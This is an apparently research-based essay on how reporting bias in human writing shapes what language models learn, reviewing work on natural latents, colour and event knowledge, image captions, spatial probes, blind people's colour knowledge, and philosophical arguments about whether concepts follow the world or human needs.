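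Average reporting rates can also mislead. People might mention half of all such facts 10% of the time and the other half never, which still averages 5%. A hundred posts would then settle nearly all the facts in the first half and none in the second, leaving an average of half a bit of uncertainty per fact.

### Merged categories

When the walker writes "trees" for both beeches and hornbeams, she describes both accurately but doesn't distinguish them. If half the trees are beeches, half are hornbeams, and every writer calls both kinds "trees", a reader lacks the one bit of information needed to tell which kind any particular tree is, however many posts they read.

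Using one word for two different things affects concepts more directly than the other effects do. Someone who has only ever read about two species as "trees" may not suspect that they differ, whereas someone who doesn't know what a bridge is made of can at least ask. But the merging has to be almost universal to do lasting damage. A few botanists who distinguish the two species will restore the difference, as will people who describe the bark and the leaves without knowing either name.

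Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study merging in single remarks. Their starting point is that the uncertainty about what a speaker meant has two parts:

H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there. The second is the information that the listener would have gotten from the situation but can't get from the words alone. Cheng and Cotterell prove that together the two limit how often anyone can recover the meaning from any representation of the words, however much text was used to produce it.

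Mandarin speakers, for example, can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. After a dinner for two, one person can ask whether the other has chewing gum without saying "you". Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked the pronoun, and estimated that no method could identify the right pronoun in more than about 93% of them from the words alone. Reading the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time. The language models they tested did little better, though larger models might improve on that.

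The ceiling applies to remarks in isolation. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model that read the whole script could do better without seeing the dinner table. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for a model's answers, which can't contain more information about the correct answer than the text the model receives. In both cases, the missing information is about what a particular person meant or wanted, so a model that can't tell who has the chewing gum may still have good concepts of "I" and "you".

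### What natural latents guarantee

The limits described so far mostly concern how much a model can learn, while the theorems about natural latents address how it will organise what it learns. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent a mediator if it satisfies mediation and a redund if it satisfies redundancy, so a natural latent is both.

Their first theorem is that a mediator determines a redund. Suppose one latent, Λ (the mediator), explains everything that two collections of posts have in common, and a reader can work out another latent, Λ′ (the redund), from either collection alone. Both collections then contain the information about Λ′. Since Λ explains everything they share, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

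The theorem also tolerates some error:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The mediation error measures how far the parts are from being independent given Λ, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing one of the parts. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

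For the footbridge, the redundancy error is (1 − r)ⁿ, as given in the table. With a 5% reporting rate and 100 posts in each collection, any latent that fully explains what the collections have in common leaves at most 0.012 bits of uncertainty about the timber. With one post in each, the limit is 1.9 bits, which tells us nothing because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. The timber is therefore very nearly a natural latent of the larger collections, but it would not be one at all if people never mentioned it. Similarly, temperature is a natural latent of a gas even if nobody writes about it, but it can be a natural latent of a corpus only if it can be inferred from the corpus.

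The second theorem, guaranteed translatability, concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the same pair of observables. Each agent has a latent that mediates between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" follows from the first theorem, because Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if", Bob could use either observable as his latent, since each trivially accounts for everything the two have in common. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observable, which is the definition of redundancy. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

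Alice and Bob need to agree only about those two observables. Two language models that learn the same corpus well nearly meet this condition if the observables are two parts of the corpus. The theorem then guarantees that a natural latent in one model is a function of any mediator in the other, however selective the corpus is. Two models trained only on the posts about bananas would agree with each other, but both could be wrong about the bananas. We should therefore expect two models trained on the same text to share concepts, and that match doesn't show that the concepts would suit someone who had looked at the fruit.

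The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, or that a neural network will use one if it does. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a network might use one. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it suits a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel.

### From readers of text to observers of the world

Suppose Alice has read about a heated hall, and Bob has spent a year inside it with a thermometer. Her observables are sentences and his are temperature readings, so the second theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

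The first theorem still gives a partial connection. Suppose two groups of people write about opposite ends of the hall, and each group mentions the temperature often and accurately enough for a reader to work it out. The temperature is then a redund over the two collections. If Alice has a latent that fully explains what the collections have in common, it must determine the temperature, even if the writers also share a language, a guidebook and a habit of complaining about draughts. Her latent would have to include those things as well, so it would mix facts about the hall with facts about its visitors.

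The result depends on what the visitors write. If they only call the hall "comfortable" or "too hot", Alice can recover that division and perhaps nothing finer. Bob could translate his readings into her concept with some knowledge of people, but she could not translate her concept back into his readings. The text would then preserve the concept that depends on human bodies.

Alice also needs some way to connect her words to Bob's hall. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines a human and an intelligent ant whose communities have no concepts in common. By coincidence, their languages use the same words, and the probability of each word following others is the same in both. A model trained on either language would learn the same thing, so nothing it learned would determine whether a word referred to something in the human's world or in the ant's. Nissani concludes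 that language models can't understand what they produce.

The thought experiment requires only that such a coincidence be possible, however improbable. Every pattern in what people write about ice, kettles and fevers would need an exact counterpart in what ants write about something else. Two worlds that matched so closely would share a great deal of structure, even if they contained entirely different things. Nissani therefore gives a good reason to think that text alone doesn't determine what words refer to, but a much weaker reason to think that it doesn't determine the structure of the world. The example also relies on something close to premise 3, because Nissani takes a creature's concepts to depend on its senses, instincts and interests as well as its environment.

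A few shared observations would help settle what the words refer to. If Bob reads 19°C on the thermometer and Alice finds the same reading in a dated post, they can use it to start matching his concepts with hers. Pairs of images and captions provide many such shared observations. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one network processes images, another processes captions, and the two are trained to give similar outputs for each pair. The captions omit some features of the images and get others wrong. In one example, the caption for an image of a large black cat describes a red cat and doesn't mention its size.

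Cai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best representations for this task depend only on the features that captions include and don't alter. This applies to the image network too, even though the image shows the cat's size. Adding more image-caption pairs doesn't help if people keep writing the same sort of captions. In simulations with ten features, the researchers could hardly predict the omitted features from the representations when those features were unrelated to the others, but could partly predict them when they were correlated.

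An observer that learns only by matching what it sees to human descriptions can therefore fail to represent what those descriptions leave out. The theorem assumes that the network doesn't need the cat's size for any other task, whereas a robot that had to pick the cat up would need it.

### The collective world model

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, give a more optimistic account of how information about the world reaches a language model. They suggest that each person builds an internal model of the world by perceiving and acting in the small part of it they experience. When people communicate, they draw on their own models and change those of their listeners. Their shared language comes to hold knowledge that no single person has. Taniguchi and colleagues call this a collective world model, and compare a text corpus to its fossil record.

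In their account, society encodes its experience into language and the language model decodes it:

people's internal states → language → the model's internal states

Each sentence is a sample from a probability distribution that depends on what a society's members have perceived and done. The model learns to predict the sentences without any of those experiences. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that, because language is the "sole informational bottleneck" between people and the model, a model that predicts language well must develop internal states whose relations mirror those among human concepts. They see an early sign of this in simpler programs that represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gives a result close to "Paris".

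A bottleneck implies that everything the model learned about human concepts came through language. By the data processing inequality, this limits how closely the model can mirror those concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model mirrors them. If people can tell a beech from a hornbeam by sight but always write "tree", a model could predict every sentence as well as possible with one concept where people have two. The natural latent theorems provide such a guarantee, but only for latents that a reader can recover from separate parts of the text, and only if the model's own latents account for what those parts have in common.

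Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis has little direct evidence and that their framework doesn't fully cover pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. This gap is important because pragmatics includes the reasons people leave things out, such as Grice's maxims. A theory of how society encodes its experience needs to explain why people write about plane crashes far more often than about breathing.

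The collective world model is a strong version of premise 2, since the language model inherits its structure from people. That structure need not be arbitrary, because in this account people developed their language while trying to predict a world they all lived in. Taniguchi and colleagues use this to explain why models trained on text and models trained on images come to resemble each other. They also expect a language that develops among agents with the same kind of body, in the same environment, to help each agent learn about that environment, but they make no such prediction for a creature with a different body.

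## What language models miss and what they recover

The limits described so far hold for any possible model. Researchers have also tested how much real models inherit from the selection in their text, mostly by asking them about things that text misrepresents. A model that only learned how often text mentions things would treat dying as an everyday activity and most bananas as green. Models from 2020 came fairly close to this. Later models have recovered a good deal that people seldom write down, though the newest models in most published tests date from 2024.

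### Breathing, dying and bananas

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons on three language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, and compared these estimates with the scores each model gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

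All three models were further from the real frequencies than Google's phrase counts. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which is zero when they match, was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates for blinking and eating but worse estimates for breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT's top-scoring ending for "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT overestimated how often people die because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from the web, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

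They also tried to use remarks that reveal what people expect, like the complaint that a banana is *still* green. If someone writes that a girl found a bug in her cereal "yet somehow she did not lose her appetite", a reader can infer that people usually would. The researchers scored sentences of this kind to help models choose the more likely of two outcomes, but accuracy usually fell slightly. The text contained the evidence needed to correct the bias, but these models could not use it because they were not sensitive enough to the word "not". For example, they rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

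Colours make a cleaner test because people broadly agree about them. In *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

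The researchers then tested 14 text-only models with prompts like "Most bananas are ___", keeping the best result from several phrasings. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the counts from books (about 0.63) than with people's ratings (an average of 0.40 to 0.43, depending on the type of object). When the researchers trained a small add-on to read colours from each model's representations, CLIP, which learns from images with captions, did better than the text-only models. Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can understand.

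A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table gives results for objects with one typical colour, after each model had seen five worked examples. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the model's top answer was the typical colour. The other two columns compare the model's ranking of all 11 colours with people's ratings and with the counts from books. The GPT-3 sizes are third-party estimates.

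| Source of answers | Parameters | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Correlation with books |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counts from books | – | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
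| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As GPT-3 grew, its answers first became more like the books, then became closer to people's judgments than to the books. Of ten remaining errors that the researchers examined in the largest PaLM, they considered only one, calling picnic baskets red, a clear mistake.

Five worked examples raised the largest PaLM's accuracy over all 521 objects from 43% to 65%. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of several hundred other objects, so they must mainly have shown it what kind of answer to give. The model had therefore probably already learned some of the colours that it got wrong without examples.

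It is less clear how the models acquired that knowledge. Liu and colleagues counted only colour words directly beside an object's name, and a large model may remember longer passages that state the typical colour. It may also have learned to expect different colours after "most" than after "I bought a". Either would correct the count of green bananas, but the first explanation requires only memory, while the second requires the model to have learned something about how people choose what to mention.

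### Events that could and couldn't happen

Language models are trained to predict text, so a biased prediction in any of these tests doesn't prove that the model represents the world inaccurately. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", so a perfect predictor would give "green" the higher probability in many sentences even if it also encoded that most bananas are yellow.

The difficulty affects a larger set of experiments by Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They gave five models pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked which sentence in each pair got the higher probability. In some pairs, one of the events was nearly impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

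The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in about 96% of the first kind of pair but only 78% of the second. People's average ratings were higher for the sensible sentence in 100% of the first kind and 95% of the second. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained in MPT, the largest tested, which has 30 billion parameters.

Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events because they are unlikely, so text may mention a boy tutoring his nanny about as often as a nanny tutoring a boy, but it hardly ever mentions a laptop buying a teacher. Another explanation is that the impossible sentences broke a rule about the verb, such as that "buy" needs a living subject. A model can learn this rule from grammar and word use without understanding much about laptops.

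The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, writing for example that an instructor purchased a computer, people's ratings barely changed, but the models' scores for the two versions were only loosely related. Even so, a simple classifier could usually tell plausible sentences from implausible ones from the models' internal activity, so that activity apparently tracked plausibility better than the models' predictions did.

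Newer models still had this problem in 2025, at least in their predictions. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports a test that paired possible sentences with impossible ones containing a word that suited the topic. For example, a brake cannot give a car a parking ticket, but the word "brake" suits a sentence about cars. Every model tested performed at chance or worse on these pairs, rating the impossible sentence as more probable at least half the time.

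Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models instead. Their study, *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025) describing events that are probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) or inconceivable (using yesterday). All four kinds of sentence are estimated to be about equally rare in text, so a model can't sort them just by how often they appeared in its training text.

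For each pair of categories, the researchers gave a model many matched sentences, recorded its internal activity at the final full stop, and subtracted one recording from the other. The average of these differences is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify two new sentences, they checked whose recording lay further along that direction. They then tested the directions on sentences from three other studies, which involved different kinds of impossibility, such as a baby born with wings.

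In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. This held for sentences designed to mislead, including some from an earlier study that the parking-ticket test also drew on. According to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, which carries Brown's account of the work, the directions could tell even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy. Smaller models did much worse. The model that the researchers followed during training learned to separate nonsense from everything else first, and the improbable from the impossible last.

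The directions also matched people's uncertainty. The researchers fitted a simple formula to people's answers about some events, then used the directions to predict what share of people would call other events possible. Only 5% of people thought someone could clean a cloud. The directions in one model, Gemma 2, gave 9%, while predictions based on its sentence probabilities gave 57%. People were almost evenly divided on whether someone could stay awake for five days, and the directions gave 67%.

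None of these models is large by current standards. The biggest has 13 billion parameters, and Neuroscience News puts today's largest at more than a trillion. Lepori and colleagues also started with four categories that people had drawn up and looked for directions that matched them, so the study can't show that a model would sort events this way in its own processing. They offer only preliminary evidence that the directions affect what a model writes.

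For premise 2, the match with human judgment is hard to interpret. People are right about fire, so a model would match their judgments about fire and cold drinks whether it had inherited their ideas about what can happen or had worked out how fire behaves. Cases where people are usually wrong would be more informative. For instance, many people expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. Lepori and colleagues suggest using their method to test which violations of physics a model treats as impossible. Such a test could include sentences about the runner's ball, although the models have also been trained on physics textbooks that give the right answer.

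### What captions leave out

Captions show the effects of omission more directly, because researchers can compare a caption with the picture it describes. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after.

Grice's maxims explain much of this. People usually write "a cat and a dog" under a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog. Mentioning the left would make the arrangement seem important and raise the question of whose left. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers need the number. People also don't mention that a picture has no parrots, or that the ball a boy has just thrown will come down. They would include these details if a question required them, but someone captioning a picture for strangers seldom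 has such a question to answer.

The researchers searched several collections of captions for relevant words and checked samples by hand, since a phrase like "right of way" doesn't describe position. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, all the spatial relations they looked for combined appeared in roughly 0.1% of captions, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

Models then had to choose the right description of a picture. The table compares one of the larger versions of OpenCLIP, which was trained only on LAION, with OpenAI's o1, whose training data are not public. People scored 100% on every task.

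| Type of information | Share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP | o1 | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26% | 98% | 25% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 60% | 88% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13% | 65% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 59% | 97% | 50% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not". Three of the four descriptions in each question denied something that was true of the object, so a model that ignored "not" would usually pick one of those.

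More data of the same kind helped little. The researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. Greater scale did not improve performance on spatial relations or on before and after, and it barely improved negation. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing, though the researchers acknowledge that such projections can fail. They also tested a model trained on translated captions in other languages, which did slightly better on negation and worse on everything else. They conclude that speakers of every language leave these things out, which is a lot to infer from one small model.

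Changing the instructions made much more difference. The researchers had people caption 100 photographs, some with the original instructions for COCO, a well-known set of captioned images, and some with instructions that asked for all four types of information. With the second set, negation rose from 2% of captions to 52%, before-and-after relations from 2% to 44%, counts from 23% to 39%, and spatial relations from 8% to 14%. Requiring longer captions wasn't enough, because people wrote more of what they already tended to include.

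The researchers lacked the resources to train a large model on captions of this kind, so they instead trained an existing model on about 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the missing information was part of the problem. It doesn't rule out other causes, such as the way these models learn.

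The results for OpenCLIP fit the theorem by Cai and colleagues that a network trained only to match images with captions will keep the features that captions mention. The cat's position is visible in the photograph, but OpenCLIP barely used it. This is probably the clearest case in which human habits of description have left a gap in a model's representations, and not just in its estimates of how common things are. The high scores of o1 and some other models show that models trained on human data can avoid this gap. All the models in the study had appeared by 2024, so current systems may no longer make the remaining errors.

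Many of these omissions, like the failure to mention breathing, reveal little about specifically human interests. Captions are also an unusually narrow kind of text. A model also trained on route directions and furniture instructions will encounter "left of" far more often, in contexts where a mistake would matter.

### Maps and dates

Models also learn things that hardly anyone sets out to teach them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the models' internal activity. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of that activity, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe roughly located places that had not been used to fit it. Similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

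Gurnee and Tegmark also left entire countries out when fitting the probe. The probe tended to position places within a missing country correctly relative to one another, but put the whole group in the wrong part of the world. This suggests that the models held something like a map, and that the probe had to learn how to line it up with latitude and longitude.

Encyclopaedias print some of the information, such as coordinates and dates of birth, but a model could learn a map without being given coordinates. Suppose a church stands 6 km east of a mill, and a quarry 8 km north of the mill. One person writes that a farm is 5 km from the mill, which puts it on a circle around the mill. Another writes that it is 5 km from the church, which leaves two possible positions, both 3 km east of the mill and either 4 km north or 4 km south of it. A third writes that it is 5 km from the quarry, and only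 the northern position fits. Together the three statements locate the farm, though none of the writers needed to know its position on a map or intended to describe one.

A map is also a compact way to store such remarks. A thousand places have 499,500 distances between them, but on a flat map 1,997 numbers determine them all. (That is two coordinates per place, minus three because sliding or turning the whole map doesn't change any distance.) Limited capacity therefore favors learning the map, and a model that has learned it can estimate distances that nobody has ever mentioned.

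Even a fact that people never report can leave traces in what they do mention, as the footbridge's timber did when people wrote about slipping. A farm's location leaves many more traces because it affects journey times, weather, deliveries and which school the children go to. Facts that influence many other things are hard to leave out of a corpus completely, and natural abstractions are supposed to be of this kind.

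### The shape of colour

Language models recover some of the similarities that people see between colours. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, although the models had learned only from text. Marjieh and colleagues (2023) later asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours were, and the ratings reproduced the colour wheel.

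Few people write that orange is between red and yellow, but people do write about sunsets, ripening fruit, rust and paint. In such writing, a word for one colour often appears where a word for a neighbouring colour would also fit. As with the farm, many loose constraints could together produce a fairly precise arrangement. Web pages also list numerical codes for named colours, which may have helped the later models.

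But the colour structure the models recovered depends partly on human eyes. The wavelengths of visible light run in a line from red to violet. People see the two ends as similar, which is why artists can bend the line into a wheel. An animal with different receptors in its eyes would arrange the same lights differently. A map of places would be useful to almost any creature that travelled between them, but the colour wheel would mainly help a creature that saw as people do or wanted to understand people.

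Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and that this difference was partly related to how people use colour words. So text-only models can recover structure that writers never set out to convey, though human perception and habits of speech can both affect that structure.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it, largely from what sighted people tell them. In a study by Marmor (1978), students who had lost their sight early in life judged how similar colour names were, and their judgements roughly matched the colour wheel, much as those of the later language models did.

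They do less well on the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people who were blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by appearance. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, we would expect more agreement about colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of these features to put into words. The answers suggested that blind people inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

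Ostarek and colleagues (2019) replied that ordinary language contains little useful information about animals' colours, even though people can easily supply it when asked. Kauf and colleagues cite this exchange as evidence that reporting bias affects human learners too.

A later study by Kim and colleagues (2021) shows the difference between knowing a fact and understanding a concept. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour and two cars to be different colours, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants had learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colour of bananas.

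This supports the earlier point that changed frequencies distort a learner's beliefs more than its concepts. The comparison between blind people and language models has a weakness, because blind people have human bodies, human interests and four other senses. They have also heard far less language than a large model reads. A model might therefore do better than a blind person on the color of bananas, and worse on anything that depends on having handled one.

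### Predicting more than writers understood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. If he is right, learning to predict text could take models beyond what the writers understood, which they could hardly achieve by copying alone.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone with a computer can produce such a list by choosing the primes and multiplying them. But someone reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. For very large primes, no known method on an ordinary computer could do this in a reasonable time.

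A scientific paper is a less extreme example. The researchers didn't need to foresee their results, because they ran the experiment and wrote down what happened. To predict those results well from the method alone, a model must have learned something about what produced them. The same goes for news reports about events that surprised the reporters. In such cases, training pushes a model towards the causes of the text, some of which lie outside any writer's mind.

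This bears on premise 2, because people's interests don't determine everything in the texts they choose to write. Someone decided to put a rain gauge in the wood and publish the readings, but the readings depended on how much rain fell. A model that gets better at predicting them must be learning about rain, at least to the extent that the earlier text contains clues to the readings.

The argument is about what would improve a model's predictions, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. No model will factor the largest numbers on the list, and on many hard passages a model may make only a vague guess and improve its score more easily elsewhere. Common, easy text leaves plenty of room for such improvement, and most of it is about the usual human topics.

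Yudkowsky also thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do, because a model's task is different from being a human, and harder. If he is right, a model could inherit its writers' choice of subjects without inheriting their way of thinking. But this would also weaken one of the main reasons to expect human concepts in a model, unless the world itself favours those concepts.

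### Whether models can correct for their authors

What people write depends partly on their beliefs and aims. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas proposes that language models infer the beliefs and aims behind a passage and use them to predict the rest of it. The writers in a training corpus contradict one another, but a writer's beliefs and aims usually stay much the same within one document, so inferring them from the opening lines helps predict what follows. In a small demonstration, Andreas trained a network on invented documents whose authors held different beliefs, and it learned to continue a document consistently with the beliefs its opening implied. He considers real models' ability to do this limited and error-prone.

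Under the proposal, a model can represent human interests instead of only absorbing the distortion they cause, which could help it correct for them. Suppose two people cross the wood and write about it, and neither mentions the footbridge. One is an inspector, who would report a broken bridge 99% of the time, and the other is a walker, who would report one 5% of the time. Neither would report a sound bridge. A reader who began with a 50% probability that the bridge was out should lower it to about 1% after reading the inspector's report, but only to about 49% after reading the walker's post. To judge how much each omission reveals about the bridge, the reader needs some idea of what each writer was trying to do.

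A model might naturally learn such corrections, because it has to predict what both inspectors and walkers write. It may be more efficient to estimate what the wood is like and what each sort of writer would mention than to learn every sort of text separately. This could explain the larger models' success with bananas, and the gap between what models predict and what their internal activity reveals. But none of these studies tested whether the models correct for who wrote the text, and the larger models may have succeeded with bananas only by remembering plain statements of fact.

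Training rewards a model for predicting what the walker wrote, with the same omissions, rather than for correcting it. Whether the model gives its best estimate of the bridge's condition or just writes what a walker would write depends on the prompt and on any later training.

Biases that all writers share are harder to correct, because a model can't find them by comparing one writer with another. People do sometimes describe their own blind spots. A model can learn from Gordon and Van Durme's paper that text underreports breathing, and researchers have written extensively about what people fail to notice. But a model can correct a shared bias only if someone has drawn the relevant distinction at least once, or if the neglected feature affects something that people do mention. Suppose two kinds of bridge differed only in a way that no writer had ever noticed and that never affected anything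 they wrote about. A model could know a great deal about the writers' interests and still have no reason to suspect that there were two kinds.

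## Whether human vocabulary follows the world or human needs

Premise 3 of the argument from human authorship is that minds with other interests would have formed other concepts. Nobody has met such a mind, but people's interests also differ, so their vocabularies give some indication of which concepts change with their needs. Words are an imperfect guide, because people have concepts they can't name and often use one word for several concepts.

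### Oaks, weeds and onions

The philosopher John Dupré has argued since the early 1980s that everyday names for living things often group them differently than biology does, and that the everyday groupings are not mistakes. Some words reflect human needs more than others in how they group things.

Oaks have acorns, similar wood and a common ancestor, so someone who learns that a tree is an oak can predict a good deal more about it. Carpenters, pig farmers and botanists all use the concept, although they want different things from the tree. A creature that ate only grass might never form the concept of an oak, but grouping oaks together would help it if it ever had to predict how far a tree disease would spread.

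A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. A poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and a prized flower in a garden. Creatures that grew nothing would have no use for the concept. But weeds have more in common than being unwelcome. Digging the soil favours plants that grow fast and scatter many seeds, so an ecologist with no garden might still group many of the same plants together.

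Botanists put onions, garlic and leeks in one genus, *Allium*. Cooks call several species in it onions but keep garlic separate, a division that Dupré notes is important in cooking but has no special standing in botany. The genus is in the same family as daffodils, whose bulbs are poisonous, so cooks have good reason to group onions with carrots and celery instead. Marti, Wu and colleagues recount in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one.

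The cook's and the botanist's groupings cut across each other, but the same person can use both. Dupré concludes that the world contains many real divisions and that people's purposes determine which ones they use. On this view, premise 3 is partly right. Other interests would lead to other concepts, but every mind would choose from the same set of divisions. This helps the natural abstraction hypothesis more if the set is small, because minds with different aims would then often choose the same divisions.

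### How a toddler learns "apple"

Wentworth's argument about how babies learn the word "apple" suggests that the stock of candidate concepts is at least far smaller than it might have been. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, a number about 2.4 million digits long. A rule for "apple" must classify every one of them as an apple or not, and each labelled image settles only one of those classifications. Yet toddlers learn the word from one to three apples.

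The examples narrow down what "apple" could mean, because most of what a child sees contains no apples. Suppose each category a child might consider applies to one scene in a thousand. One example would then rule out all but about a thousandth of the wrong categories, and three would leave about one in a billion. A child could start with hundreds of millions of candidates and still learn the word, but there are far more possible rules than that.

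Wentworth thinks children form a category before they hear the word for it, mostly through unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in what they see without anyone naming it. A parent teaching the word must also have formed roughly the same category, or the child would attach the word to something else.

Readers of the argument objected that the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some rules before seeing any data, does most to narrow down the possible rules. One reader pointed out that a neural network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) rules. Specifying one of them takes at most 64 trillion bits, a number with 14 digits, whereas specifying one of all the possible rules takes a number of bits with 2.4 million digits. Choosing the network makes this difference before it has seen any pictures.

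This calculation makes built-in bias look more helpful than it is. Even a badly designed finite system would exclude nearly all the rules, because most have no description shorter than a full list of answers. The remaining rules would still include vast numbers that nobody would recognise as categories. Counting rules doesn't show how much of the useful narrowing comes from the learner and how much from the world.

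The argument also does not rule out that the head start is specifically human, in which case people would agree about apples even if no other kind of mind thought of the category. Wentworth extends the argument to dogs and neural networks, which need more examples than children but far fewer than they would if they had to consider every rule. Dogs are better evidence than other people, but they are still mammals, and people have bred them to live with humans. The argument gives a good reason to think that categories come before words, but it does not establish where the categories come from.

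### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem which implies that we can't fully explain why apples share a word by saying that they are more like one another than they are like other things. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, and predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one. Three objects, such as an oak, a beech and a teapot, therefore have eight predicates.

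| Predicate | Oak | Beech | Teapot |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None of the three | no | no | no |
| Oak | yes | no | no |
| Beech | no | yes | no |
| Teapot | no | no | yes |
| Oak or beech | yes | yes | no |
| Oak or teapot | yes | no | yes |
| Beech or teapot | no | yes | yes |
| Any of the three | yes | yes | yes |

Two predicates are true of both the oak and the beech: "oak or beech" and "any of the three". The oak and the teapot also share two predicates, as do the beech and the teapot. For n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. By this count, the ugly duckling has as much in common with each of the other ducklings as they have with one another.

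Which properties seem contrived depends on the language. In English, "oak or teapot" seems contrived and "tree" does not. If people had a basic word for "oak or teapot", say "quonk", but none for "tree", they would have to describe the two trees as "whatever is an oak or isn't a quonk".

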